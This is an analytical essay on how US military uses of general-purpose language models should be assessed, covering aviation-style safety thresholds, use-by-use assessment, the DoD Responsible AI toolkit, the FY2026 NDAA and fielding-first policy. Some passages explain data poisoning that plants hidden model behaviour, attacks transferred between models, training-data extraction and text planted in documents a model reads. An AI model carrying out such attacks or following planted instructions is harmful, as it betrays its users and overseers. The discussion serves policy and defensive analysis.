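Showing by testing that an aircraft fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Much of the work is checking that the failures are independent, since one fire or manufacturing error could disable both pumps.

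For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which the maker checks that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The FAA also warns that a low calculated probability of failure is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

This method would be hard to apply to a language model. The model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and a second copy would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. Nobody can write complete requirements for "answer whatever the user asks". A language model is therefore unlikely to meet the strictest thresholds on its own, although a system that combines it with independent checks might.

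### Safety depends on the use

The argument's first premise is that military systems "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract", a phrase from an introductory post by the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf and Myers West compare the problem to aircraft certification. Regulators approve a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. They have no test for a generic vehicle that might fly, float or drive. A general-purpose model poses the same problem, because nobody could finish listing everything that could go wrong in every possible use.

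This premise is sound, but it doesn't justify a ban on general-purpose models, because the military could set thresholds for each use instead of for the model itself. The FAA's limits similarly apply to failures of a function. A screen that shows altitude to pilots would face very different requirements from the same kind of screen showing films to passengers. Khlaaf and Myers West also write that assessments should address specific use cases, so they and their critics disagree less than it first appears.

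They differ more over whether an armed force can keep a model to the uses it has assessed. Any user can give a language model a new task, whereas a passenger's film screen will not start guiding the pilot. The FAA's evidence also depends on crews following approved operating procedures, and a chat window that accepts any question has no real equivalent. An armed force therefore needs to back its thresholds for each use with technical limits, training or supervision.

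Established practice is also more flexible about numbers than the two papers suggest. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. An armed force could do the same for some uses of a language model. Evacuation equipment still has a defined job, however, so the exemption weakens only the case for requiring a probability, not the case for requiring a defined task.

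### Office work

Most people who use general-purpose models in the military probably do work that doesn't involve weapons. The Pentagon was opening ChatGPT and Grok to its 3 million military and civilian workers through GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). More than 2 million people used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures don't show what people used it for, but some of the use is ordinary paperwork. Officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

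The FAA's scheme sets no probability limit for failures that have no safety effect. The maker of a passenger entertainment system mainly has to show that it cannot interfere with systems that affect safety. By the same logic, a clerk should not need a safety case to shorten an email with AI. This is a strong argument against requiring a numerical threshold before every military use.

But someone still has to establish that a failure would be harmless, and calling a task office work doesn't establish that. A summary of a maintenance log, for example, could leave out a cracked rotor blade. The same model may also do much more dangerous work elsewhere. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic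 Fury, a campaign of US strikes. Years of using Claude for email without harm would be very little evidence that it was safe to use for targeting.

### Who sets the threshold

A second premise is that society, rather than the companies selling AI, should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West take it from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of everyday life.

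The paper argues that no public body has set limits of this kind for AI, so companies have set their own and justified them by citing a race with China. It points out that Starr wanted explicit limits on risk even though he worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union and agreed with President Truman's decision to use atomic bombs on Japan.

The comparison is imperfect because Starr's limit was for power stations, which a government can delay until it is satisfied. Existing thresholds also owe less to public debate than the paper implies, and seem to reflect agreement among specialists more than broad democratic deliberation. The FAA traces its figures to the Concorde programme, and has since harmonised its categories with European regulators. The US military's own system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, ranks hazards by severity and probability. According to 2005 slides published by the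 defence industry association NDIA, one earlier edition gave numerical probabilities only as examples.

Still, manufacturers do not set these thresholds for themselves, and that seems to matter more here than how many people took part in the debate.

Applying the military's existing standard to AI would take some work. In slides from 2023, also from NDIA, a speaker noted that the edition then in force, MIL-STD-882E, contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in it and was considering a revision, according to later NDIA slides.

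Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on thresholds can take years or even decades, while companies update their models every few months. This is a serious objection to setting a separate threshold for every model. It is a weaker objection to setting a threshold for each use, because the number of wrong addresses a targeting team can tolerate does not change when a new model comes out.

### What company evaluations leave out

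The third premise is that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering for weaker methods. Khlaaf and Myers West have three main examples.

One kind of evaluation, the "capabilities evaluation", measures what a model can do, often with a benchmark. One objection is that safety is about the harm a system causes while performing its task, whereas a capability score mostly measures how often it succeeds. For example, a translation model could get 99% of sentences right but make most of its mistakes in addresses, where an error could do more harm.

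Another is "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and respond. In AI, the term usually means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The paper argues that this is closer to what traditional engineering calls stress testing, which probes a system with unusual inputs. It adds that a red team cannot tell which outputs are hazardous without knowing where people will use the model.

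The paper's strongest criticism is of how companies use the term "safety case". It says Google DeepMind uses safety cases to help set a safety target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target derived from an earlier analysis of risk. It also objects to proposed claims that, for example, a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Developers have not defined these words or attached a number to them, so nobody could say in advance what evidence would refute such a claim.

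They make a similar complaint about the Department of Defense. Its Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, chose capabilities evaluations over traditional safety methods. The Department then set up a unit for rapid experimentation and published little about the unit's testing methods.

The companies have a reasonable defence. A developer that releases a model publicly cannot foresee every use, and it may need to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A capabilities evaluation can address that question without a defined military task. Red-teaming also belongs in ordinary military testing, since the Department already advises testers of task-specific models to search deliberately for failures. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when combined with systematic safety methods.

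So the premise holds in a narrower form. Company evaluations can reveal hazards and help a buyer choose between models, but they do not show that a model is safe enough for a particular military job. The paper's claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is too strong for today's models, but its argument requires only that performance in unfamiliar conditions be hard to predict.

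### Shared models and exposure to attack

The fourth premise, argued by Khlaaf and colleagues, is that a commercial model gives an enemy more ways to attack the military systems connected to it.

Much of the problem starts with training data. Developers collect huge amounts of text and images from the open web, where an attacker can plant material that teaches a model hidden or faulty behaviour. Any of the many people who label the data and rate the model's answers could also introduce faults, by accident or on purpose. Military engineers normally expect traceability, a record of every component from its source to the finished product. A buyer of a commercial model has no such record for most of what went into it.

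Building a military model on a commercial one adds to the danger, because an enemy can buy access to the commercial model and practise attacks on it. The paper cites research in which attacks developed on one model also worked on others, and concludes that extra military training or safeguards might not stop them. Researchers have also recovered training data from models by asking them questions, so keeping a model's parameters secret is not a complete defence.

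Another concern in the paper is personal data. Commercial models learn from information about ordinary people, which can help an intelligence service identify, follow or target them. An adversary with access to such a model could use it against the country that produced it.

Running a model on a classified network removes some of these risks, because outsiders cannot send it questions directly. They could still plant text in documents the model will read, and isolation does not protect against data corrupted before training. The premise is therefore credible, but Khlaaf and colleagues do not show how large the risk is. They list many possible attacks without estimating how likely any is to succeed against a particular military system. Their own method would require that estimate before anyone decided whether the risk was tolerable.

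Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". But Kane and Chaudhry report that the Department later increased the number of companies authorised to supply advanced models on its most highly classified networks, going from one to eight in May 2026.

### Would purpose-built models be better?

In 2025, after the Department awarded contracts to four AI companies, Khlaaf told the news site DefenseScoop that commercial models posed a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes. The term "purpose-built" could mean two different things, and the case for each is different.

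The military could use a narrow model built for one task, such as detecting missile launchers. Such a model is easier to test, engineers can list its hazards, and the military has a better chance of tracing its data. These are good reasons to prefer a narrow model for jobs it can do well.

A government could also build a general language model only for its armed forces. This would avoid sharing a model with the enemy, and could give the military control over the training data. But the model might be worse than a commercial one, because commercial developers train on large, varied collections of text. A model trained mostly on military documents could struggle with slang, rare languages or unusual requests. If the military used it for translation, its errors might cause more deaths than its better security prevented.

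Khlaaf and colleagues offer no empirical comparison that would settle this. They list the accuracy of military-only models among the questions for policymakers to investigate, and concede that such models would still make the mistakes typical of neural networks and could leak training data. The preference for military-only language models is therefore the weakest part of their argument, at least on present evidence.

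A defined purpose has not prevented disasters either. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry describe Patriot as a mature, narrow system that had been tested for decades. A later inquiry found that when the system's assumptions failed, its operators had no way to question its output.

The 2024 paper's main examples of harmful military AI are also narrow systems. The paper says Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which helped select targets in Gaza, contributed to many civilian deaths, and it notes that neither is a general-purpose model. A *+972 Magazine* investigation cited by Kane and Chaudhry found that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants and that officers put its error rate at 10%. Israel's military disputes parts of that account. If the 10% figure is right, the defined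 task let officers measure Lavender's errors, and they accepted the rate they found. Setting a limit on errors would have required a separate decision.

### From missing evidence to a moratorium

The AI Now Institute argues that the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous work provides enough assurance. The moratorium would cover task-specific models as well as general-purpose ones.

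In aviation, a system normally stays out of service until its maker has shown that it is safe. Passengers lose little if a new aircraft arrives a year late, but in a war, people can also die because of a delay. For example, if there are too few linguists, a warning in an intercepted message may go untranslated. A fair decision about whether to use a model would compare its errors with what happens without it.

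Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. They are right that an average can hide a serious danger. A model could match linguists overall but occasionally invent an address, which no linguist would do. This is a reason to limit the worst errors as well as compare averages. The comparison with people is still relevant, and Kane and Chaudhry recommend testing target recognition against human analysts.

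These premises therefore don't easily justify a moratorium on every military use, since it would apply the same rule to shortening an email as to producing a target list. Even the strict view may allow exceptions. In a 2025 interview reproduced by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf acknowledged that some experimental and research contracts might not need such testing. But she objected that the Department had announced the four contracts as a way to address "critical national security challenges".

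Some people who want the military to adopt AI faster support the strict view for targeting. Kane and Chaudhry favour quicker security approvals, but write that a model that hasn't been shown to be accurate against an analyst baseline "has no business in a targeting cell".

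## The case for assessing a general-purpose model one use at a time

A targeting cell and an office that shortens emails may use the same language model, but no single standard for that model would suit both. A standard strict enough for targeting would make the office wait a long time for a tool whose mistakes waste a few minutes. Under a standard loose enough for the office, the targeting cell could use the model without the evidence that targeting requires. Some people therefore want the military to write a specification for each use instead of for the model, and to demand much more evidence for dangerous uses than for harmless ones.

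The Department of Defense has written guidance in line with this view since 2020, and Congress put a version of it into law in December 2025. So far, the guidance and the law describe how to arrive at success criteria but leave others to choose the numbers.

### From five principles to a toolkit

In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which apply both in combat and outside it. They appear in *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, a guide from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

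- **Responsible.** Personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable.** The Department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- **Reliable.** Each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
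- **Governable.** Engineers design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off if they misbehave.

The use-by-use approach comes from the reliability principle, under which testers judge a capability only within its defined uses. The Department adopted the principle more than two years before ChatGPT came out, probably with task-specific models in mind. Unlike a task-specific model, a general-purpose model doesn't come with a defined use, so someone has to supply one.

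Principles this broad can't serve as test criteria, since no tester could measure "appropriate care". In 2022, the Department published a plan with 64 lines of work for turning the principles into tools and procedures. The main product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the office released on 14 November 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). It combines questions for each stage of a project with a list of software and documents that help answer them. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* traces it to earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and to a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

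The Department also issued a memo of guidelines and guardrails for generative AI, advising its organisations on how to address the risks in advance. To put the memo into practice, the office launched a generative AI version of the toolkit on 11 December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) explains that the new version keeps the structure and much of the content of the 2023 one, with new or modified questions and 33 more tools. The Department left generative AI out of its operational test manual that same month, so the toolkit filled part of that gap.

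### One project from idea to monitoring

Suppose an air base wants a language model to turn mechanics' rough notes into maintenance reports. The base produces 2,000 reports a month, and each takes a mechanic 20 minutes to write. (The project and its numbers are invented.)

The team first has to decide whether generative AI is the right technology. The generative version has a prescreening guide for this, and the questionnaire in its Appendix 11 covers suitability, feasibility and advisability. A language model is suitable for turning notes into prose, but adding up flight hours is better left to ordinary software. Feasibility could depend on whether the hangar has a network connection and whether anyone kept old notes to test with. A suitable and feasible project could still be inadvisable, for instance if a line missing from a draft might cause a crash and nobody had time to check. The team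 should build a form with drop-down menus instead if it would save as much time.

Next, the team defines the use case by task, user and setting. For example, "Mechanics use the model to draft a report on a job they have just finished, then correct and sign it" is specific enough to exclude other uses, such as deciding whether an aircraft may fly. "Help with maintenance paperwork" is too vague because it could cover many different tasks.

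The team then writes requirements. The questions in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, the interactive form of the 2023 version, take it from what users need to what engineers can build:

- **Operational requirement:** a mechanic can finish an accurate report within ten minutes, by day or night, from typed or handwritten notes, on any of the base's three types of aircraft.
- **Functional requirement:** the system keeps every defect, part number and measurement in the notes, and adds none.
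- **Performance specification:** drafts omit no more than 1 in 200 of the safety defects recorded in the notes, and each draft arrives within 30 seconds.

The performance specification, tested under the conditions in the operational requirement, is the project's success criterion.

The team also writes "statements of concern", short descriptions of risks or opportunities that it tracks for the rest of the project. For the maintenance tool, these statements might include "the draft omits a defect that the mechanic recorded", "the draft describes a repair that nobody did" and "mechanics sign drafts without reading them".

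The team can look for such concerns with the Defense AI Guide on Risk, Appendix 1 of the toolkit. The guide covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors, so that engineers look beyond software faults. It also covers risks that change over time and affect one another. At the air base, a good first month might lead mechanics to trust the drafts and read them less carefully. They would then report fewer errors, which would make the tool look better and increase their trust further. A team that scored each risk separately could easily miss how these effects reinforce each other.

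Each concern then needs a metric. To measure omissions, the team could have experts list the safety defects in old notes, then count how many the drafts leave out. To measure careless signing, it could plant errors in some drafts during a trial and count how many the mechanics catch. In the office's object-detection example, a project can address the governability principle with tools that estimate how competent the system is to judge a particular case. The maintenance tool could likewise flag notes unlike any in its tests and leave those reports to the mechanic.

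Suppose the test notes contain 1,000 safety defects and the drafts omit four. The observed omission rate is 0.4%, below the limit of 0.5% (1 in 200), but the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%, the team would need to test about 1,830 defects with only four omissions.

The toolkit also has teams compare results with a baseline. If the base's monthly reports cover 500 safety defects, the model will leave out about two of them. If mechanics catch three-quarters of these omissions, one defect will go missing every two months:

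500 × 0.4% × 25% = 0.5 a month

The same test score can justify using the tool or rejecting it, depending on how often mechanics forget defects when they write their own reports. The tool makes flying safer if they forget one defect in 100, or five a month, but more dangerous if they forget only one in 2,000, or one every four months.

Before deployment, the team records its evidence and resolves any questions that the toolkit marks as gates, which a project should settle before moving to the next stage. After deployment, it monitors the tool for declining performance. This is difficult because a monthly sample can miss even a large decline. An inspector who checks 100 random reports a month will see about 25 safety defects. If the omission rate rose tenfold to 4%, the inspector would still find no omissions in about a third of months. The team would do better to repeat the full test whenever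 the model or the notes change.

All this work supports one use. If the squadron commander asks the same model which aircraft can safely fly tomorrow, the omission rate for single reports is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct. The commander is also less likely than the mechanics to notice a missing defect, because the mechanics did the repairs.

### Who chooses the thresholds and checks the answers

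The imaginary team at the air base set the limit of 1 in 200. CDAO describes its aim as turning principles into "concrete benchmarks for each use case", but the 2023 version has no general pass mark. It leaves projects to define the gates more precisely where necessary, including the measures and thresholds, because they know their own field best. The office promised that later versions would give more guidance on metrics for common uses. Since the generative version keeps the same structure, projects that use it probably have the same freedom.

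Letting each project set its own threshold is reasonable, because no single figure could fit both emails and aircraft. But the people who choose the threshold also want the tool to pass. A team that set a limit of 1 in 200 and measured 1 in 125 could decide that 1 in 100 was good enough. A conventional weapons programme would first have to get its approved test plan changed.

The office describes the 2023 toolkit as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own. It may still help projects that face a compulsory review. For example, the Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show that they have plans to follow the ethical principles, and a completed toolkit could serve as evidence. But that directive doesn't apply to a maintenance tool, and the reviewers who decide whether such a tool may run on a network are mainly concerned with security.

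The toolkit also does not provide an outside examiner. It lists who should be responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed for each item, and most of these people could belong to the same project. The office planned to add a tool to "ensure proper accountability" for setting and passing the gates, which suggests that the first version had no reliable way to ensure it.

CDAO's Responsible AI Division would be the natural body to check a project's answers. CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), slides from a Department information centre, describes the division as a technical adviser that coordinates tools and brings organisations together to recommend good practice. The military services and agencies carry out the work. In October 2026, GAO recommended that CDAO define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum in which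 these organisations resolve problems with responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

The long list of tools doesn't solve the problem either. The 2023 version lists more than 70, most of them industry-standard and open-source. The office said that tools built for the Department would replace many of them, and that listing a tool was not an endorsement. Generic software can be very useful for finding common faults, such as leaks of private data, but it can't show how many safety defects a model leaves out of this base's notes, because somebody has to collect the notes and list the defects first. The number of tools listed is therefore a poor guide to how much of the testing a project can do with existing tools.

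Some outsiders want the Department to fill the gap centrally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Department run its own tests for specific missions, apply standard safety thresholds during purchasing, and keep a shared store of benchmarks. A shared store would help most with uses common to many units. Dozens of air bases draft maintenance reports, for example, and it would be wasteful for each to invent its own test and limit.

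### What Congress required

The U.S. Congress made parts of this approach compulsory for the Department in its annual defence authorisation act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. The head of CDAO leads the team, and its members come from the military services, the combatant commands and several Pentagon offices. The team must write a standard assessment framework that includes performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles.

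Two of the team's duties concern uses directly. It must set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk", and it must develop processes for people to submit, review and approve use cases. Congress did not define the levels. They might look something like this invented example:

| Use of the same model | What a mistake could do | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening an email | Waste a few minutes | A check that the data may go into the model, and an author who reads the result |
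| Drafting maintenance reports | Hide a defect in an aircraft | A test on held-back notes with a fixed threshold, and a trial with mechanics |
| Ranking targets | Kill civilians | Independent operational testing, a comparison with analysts, and approval by a senior official |

Much would depend on who assigns the level, because a sponsor in a hurry could describe a tool that ranks targets as one that "drafts summaries for analysts". The word "ultimate" in the statute helps here because it refers to what people eventually do with the output, not the form the output takes.

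Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act's AI provisions, note that Congress set no performance thresholds. They find this partly understandable because numbers in a statute go out of date and are hard to change. They are more critical of the undefined terms, including use-based risk, and would have liked Congress to list the factors the team should at least consider. Their criticism is fair, because a team could comply with the text by creating three levels that differed only in the length of the form.

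The Secretary must also assess every "major artificial intelligence system" under the framework. A system counts as major if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government classes as high-impact, or whose compromise would do serious harm to operations, assets or people.
- At least 500 people in the Department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the Department's own functions, such as personnel and administration.

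The definition excludes systems that are only in research or testing. GenAI.mil would almost certainly have enough users to meet the condition, but a targeting model with 40 users would not, however many people its errors could kill. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, and that the act leaves unclear how far the framework covers them. The number of users is a sensible way to find systems that affect a lot of office work, but it is a bad measure of danger and does not fit well with levels based on the risk of each use.

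The definition also covers systems rather than uses, so the Secretary could assess GenAI.mil once, as a single major system, and report the assessment complete. The duty to set levels by use suggests assessing its riskier uses separately, but the act doesn't specify how many assessments a platform with thousands of uses needs.

Congress gave the Department four deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Department must have done |
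|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Chosen organisations to lead on AI in particular areas of work, with CDAO leading on business systems |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the assessment framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems |

By early December 2026, only the first deadline had passed, and there is little public evidence of whether the Department met it. In July, Basumallik and colleagues described the team's duties but did not report that it existed. The act requires a briefing to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of each completed step but does not require a public announcement, so the team may have been at work for months.

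CDAO officials told GAO that their policy branch was working with other agencies to compare AI use cases with existing policy and find gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. This is useful preparation for reviewing uses, but someone still has to decide what each use must achieve.

The Department has moved faster on access than on assessment. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, the month the act became law and about 18 months before the assessment framework is due. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Department 120 days to update its purchasing rules so it could bring in the most advanced models quickly, which made the new rules due about eight months before the framework. Kraus also says the Department might apply Section 1533 less cautiously than its text suggests, since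 the January 2026 strategy, which redefined responsible AI, allows more risk for the sake of speed.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the timetable is too slow for a field in which companies release new models many times a year. The slow pace matters less for the framework, whose thresholds could last for years after being written in 2027, than for the assessments. A test result from 2027 may describe a model that the air base has already replaced.

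### Risks that every use shares

Some risks come from the model itself. If an attacker has tampered with its training data to plant hidden behaviour, that behaviour could affect emails, maintenance reports and target lists. Three teams searching for it separately would duplicate work, and perhaps none would have the access or skill to find it. The assessment of each use therefore needs to draw on a shared file of evidence about the model. Section 1533 allows for some sharing, because the framework must include procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments.

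A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would add evidence from the companies. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to tell the Department about their security measures, evasions of safeguards and unprompted actions by their models. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability and 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of a model. The Senate had not passed the bill when Vincent wrote about it in October 2026. If it became law, the air base could learn of a serious new weakness in a model without having to discover it in a maintenance report, but it would still have to work out what the weakness meant for its own use.

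### Uses that nobody submits

An approval process covers only the uses that someone submits, and users of an open chat tool have little reason to submit anything. A mechanic who asks GenAI.mil whether a crack is within limits probably doesn't think of the question as a new use of AI. The toolkit allows for small projects, including "teams of one", but it assumes that the person knows there is a project.

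The numbers make individual review hopeless. The platform has had more than 2 million users in a single week. If one in 1,000 of them invented a new use that week, there would be 2,000 new uses, more than five times the 378 that the Department had reported in total by February 2026. If each review took one person a day, the Department would need 400 full-time reviewers to keep up. (The rate of invention is a guess, but even a tenth of it would produce 200 new uses a week.)

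Most of these uses would be harmless or nearly identical, so the Department could approve whole categories. Congress has taken a step in this direction for the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 6603 of the act, which calls for policies on testing standards for common AI use cases. A military category might be "shortening unclassified text that the author will check", which would cover a great deal of office work with one assessment. The weakness is in borderline cases, because the user decides which category a request belongs to. A user might treat shortening a maintenance log like shortening an email, even though someone may later rely on the summary to clear an aircraft for flight.

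For riskier uses, the Department could replace the chat window with a narrower tool. The air base's mechanics might get a form that accepts notes on one of three aircraft types and returns a draft report, with no box for other questions. The same model could run both the form and the chat tool. This restores something like an operating envelope, so it is the best option when mistakes are serious and the work is routine. However, building the form takes engineering time, and it doesn't stop a mechanic from using the chat window in another tab.

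The Department could also look for unapproved uses in its records of what people type. If one conversation in 100 involved a use that needed review, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such conversation. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal common problems. If a dangerous use made up only one conversation in 100,000, the sample would need to contain about 300,000 for the same chance. With 2 million conversations a week, that use would occur about 20 times a week. Software could search all the records for signs of it, such as questions about cracks or grid references, but testers would have to measure how many cases the software missed.

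These measures answer much of the objection for office work on an unclassified network. They are less convincing on classified networks, where more of the users plan and run operations. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the Department planned to add models at every level of classification. An intelligence officer with an open chat tool on a secret network could go from asking for a translation to asking for a target recommendation in two sentences, and the evidence supporting the tool's use for translation would not cover the recommendation.

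A sensible use-by-use approach would therefore permit open chat tools only for low-risk categories of use and keep dangerous work in separate tools with their own tests. The categories should reflect what people really ask, which planners are unlikely to guess in advance, so the Department has to let a good number of people use the tool and study what they do with it.

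## The case for fielding first and measuring use

A month after opening GenAI.mil to its staff, the Department of Defense adopted fielding first as its general policy. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo dated 9 January 2026, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). They would measure success by giving operators AI, collecting feedback within days and updating the software quickly.

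Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the memo, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but by his reasoning anyone who wants to wait has to justify the delay. He also named seven "pace-setting projects" for the rest of the Department to copy. The same measures of speed apply to two of these, GenAI.mil and Agent Network. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes.

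### Why waiting can cost more than mistakes

The case for fielding first starts with the harm from delay. If GenAI.mil saves each of 2 million users ten minutes a week (the ten minutes is a guess), it saves about 333,000 hours a week, equal to the working week of more than 8,000 people. Closing it for six months of tests would lose over 8 million hours. In a war, a staff that takes six hours to plan a resupply may lose to one that takes an hour. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that speed "defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Graham reports that the Department's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

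Commercial models also improve quickly, so a long test can keep a worse model in use. Suppose the air base's reporting tool omits 0.4% of safety defects and a new model would omit 0.2%. With 500 defects a month, each month of testing leads to one extra omission. The new model might also be worse at this task, and the base can't know that without some kind of test. But a one-week test may catch most of the danger, and if the new model is better, it would lead to far fewer extra omissions than a six-month test.

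The best argument for fielding first is that real users bring problems testers don't foresee, such as misspelt unit names, crooked scans and questions nobody planned for. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would probably escape any affordable test, but with 2 million users, it would appear within days.

Feedback works well when users can see a mistake and easily undo it, as with a badly worded email, but much less well when the mistake is hard to notice. Suppose that in one week 2,000 replies stop halfway through a sentence and 2,000 summaries leave out an important fact. Nine in ten users notice the broken replies, one in 20 notice the missing facts, and a tenth of those who notice either fault report it. The Department receives 180 reports of broken replies and 10 of missing facts, although the two faults are equally common. Engineers who fix whatever users complain about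 most would spend their time on the less dangerous fault.

### Measures of speed

Hegseth left CDAO to work out most of the measures. (The Department has since renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.) An invented example helps show what each measure would detect. A brigade receives fuel requests from 40 units every day. Its supply officers used to spend three hours combining them into one list, and a chat model now does it in 20 minutes. But the model drops one request in 200, so the list leaves out a unit about once every five days.

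Hegseth wants the Department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The criterion measures only how quickly a model is deployed, so the brigade's model could meet it by arriving on day ten and still continue to drop requests.

The measure is still useful for judging the Department's supply system, because a Department that can install a model in a month can also replace a faulty one in a month. But it is a poor way to choose between suppliers, since a company with a more accurate model could lose to one that delivers faster. Meeting it also leaves testers very little time with each new version.

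So far, the Department has found it hard to move at this pace with new suppliers. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) appeared in June 2026, but ChatGPT did not arrive until 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Later updates may go faster now that the company's systems are in place. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports the Department's announcement that ChatGPT and Grok had both cleared Impact Level 5, its highest authorisation for storing and processing sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns security, so it does not show that the brigade's list will be complete.

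CDAO must also set metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for all seven projects, which report on them monthly to the Deputy Secretary. The strategy defines neither term, but deployment velocity presumably means how quickly or how often a team puts new software into use. A team could score well by releasing ten updates a month, even if each one fixed problems caused by the one before.

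Cycle time could mean the time a team needs to turn feedback into an update, or the time a unit needs to finish a task. The second meaning is more useful because it describes the unit's work. By that measure, the brigade has improved from three hours to 20 minutes. But the list still misses a unit every five days, and the officers have less time to notice when it does.

### Two million users

Hegseth also told CDAO to measure "AI system usage", and GenAI.mil has become the Department's best example of success by that measure. The platform grew from 80,000 users at its December launch to 1.5 million in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September it had passed 2 million users in a single week. About half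 a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

Even this simple measure needs a definition. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while Hale describes them only as workers who now use the platform. A worker who opens GenAI.mil every morning provides much stronger evidence that it is useful than one who tried it once in January. "Power user" could also mean a person who logs in every day or one who sends a hundred questions a month.

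People who have other ways to do a job usually abandon a tool that wastes their time, so the Department's half a million frequent users probably include many who find it helpful. A sudden drop in use in one command would be a good reason to ask what had gone wrong.

But usage can't reveal errors that users don't notice. The brigade's supply officers would use the model every day, because it saves them nearly three hours and the missing unit isn't theirs. Usage can even rise because a tool is bad. An officer who has to ask a question four times to get a sensible answer generates four times as many queries as one who gets one on the first try.

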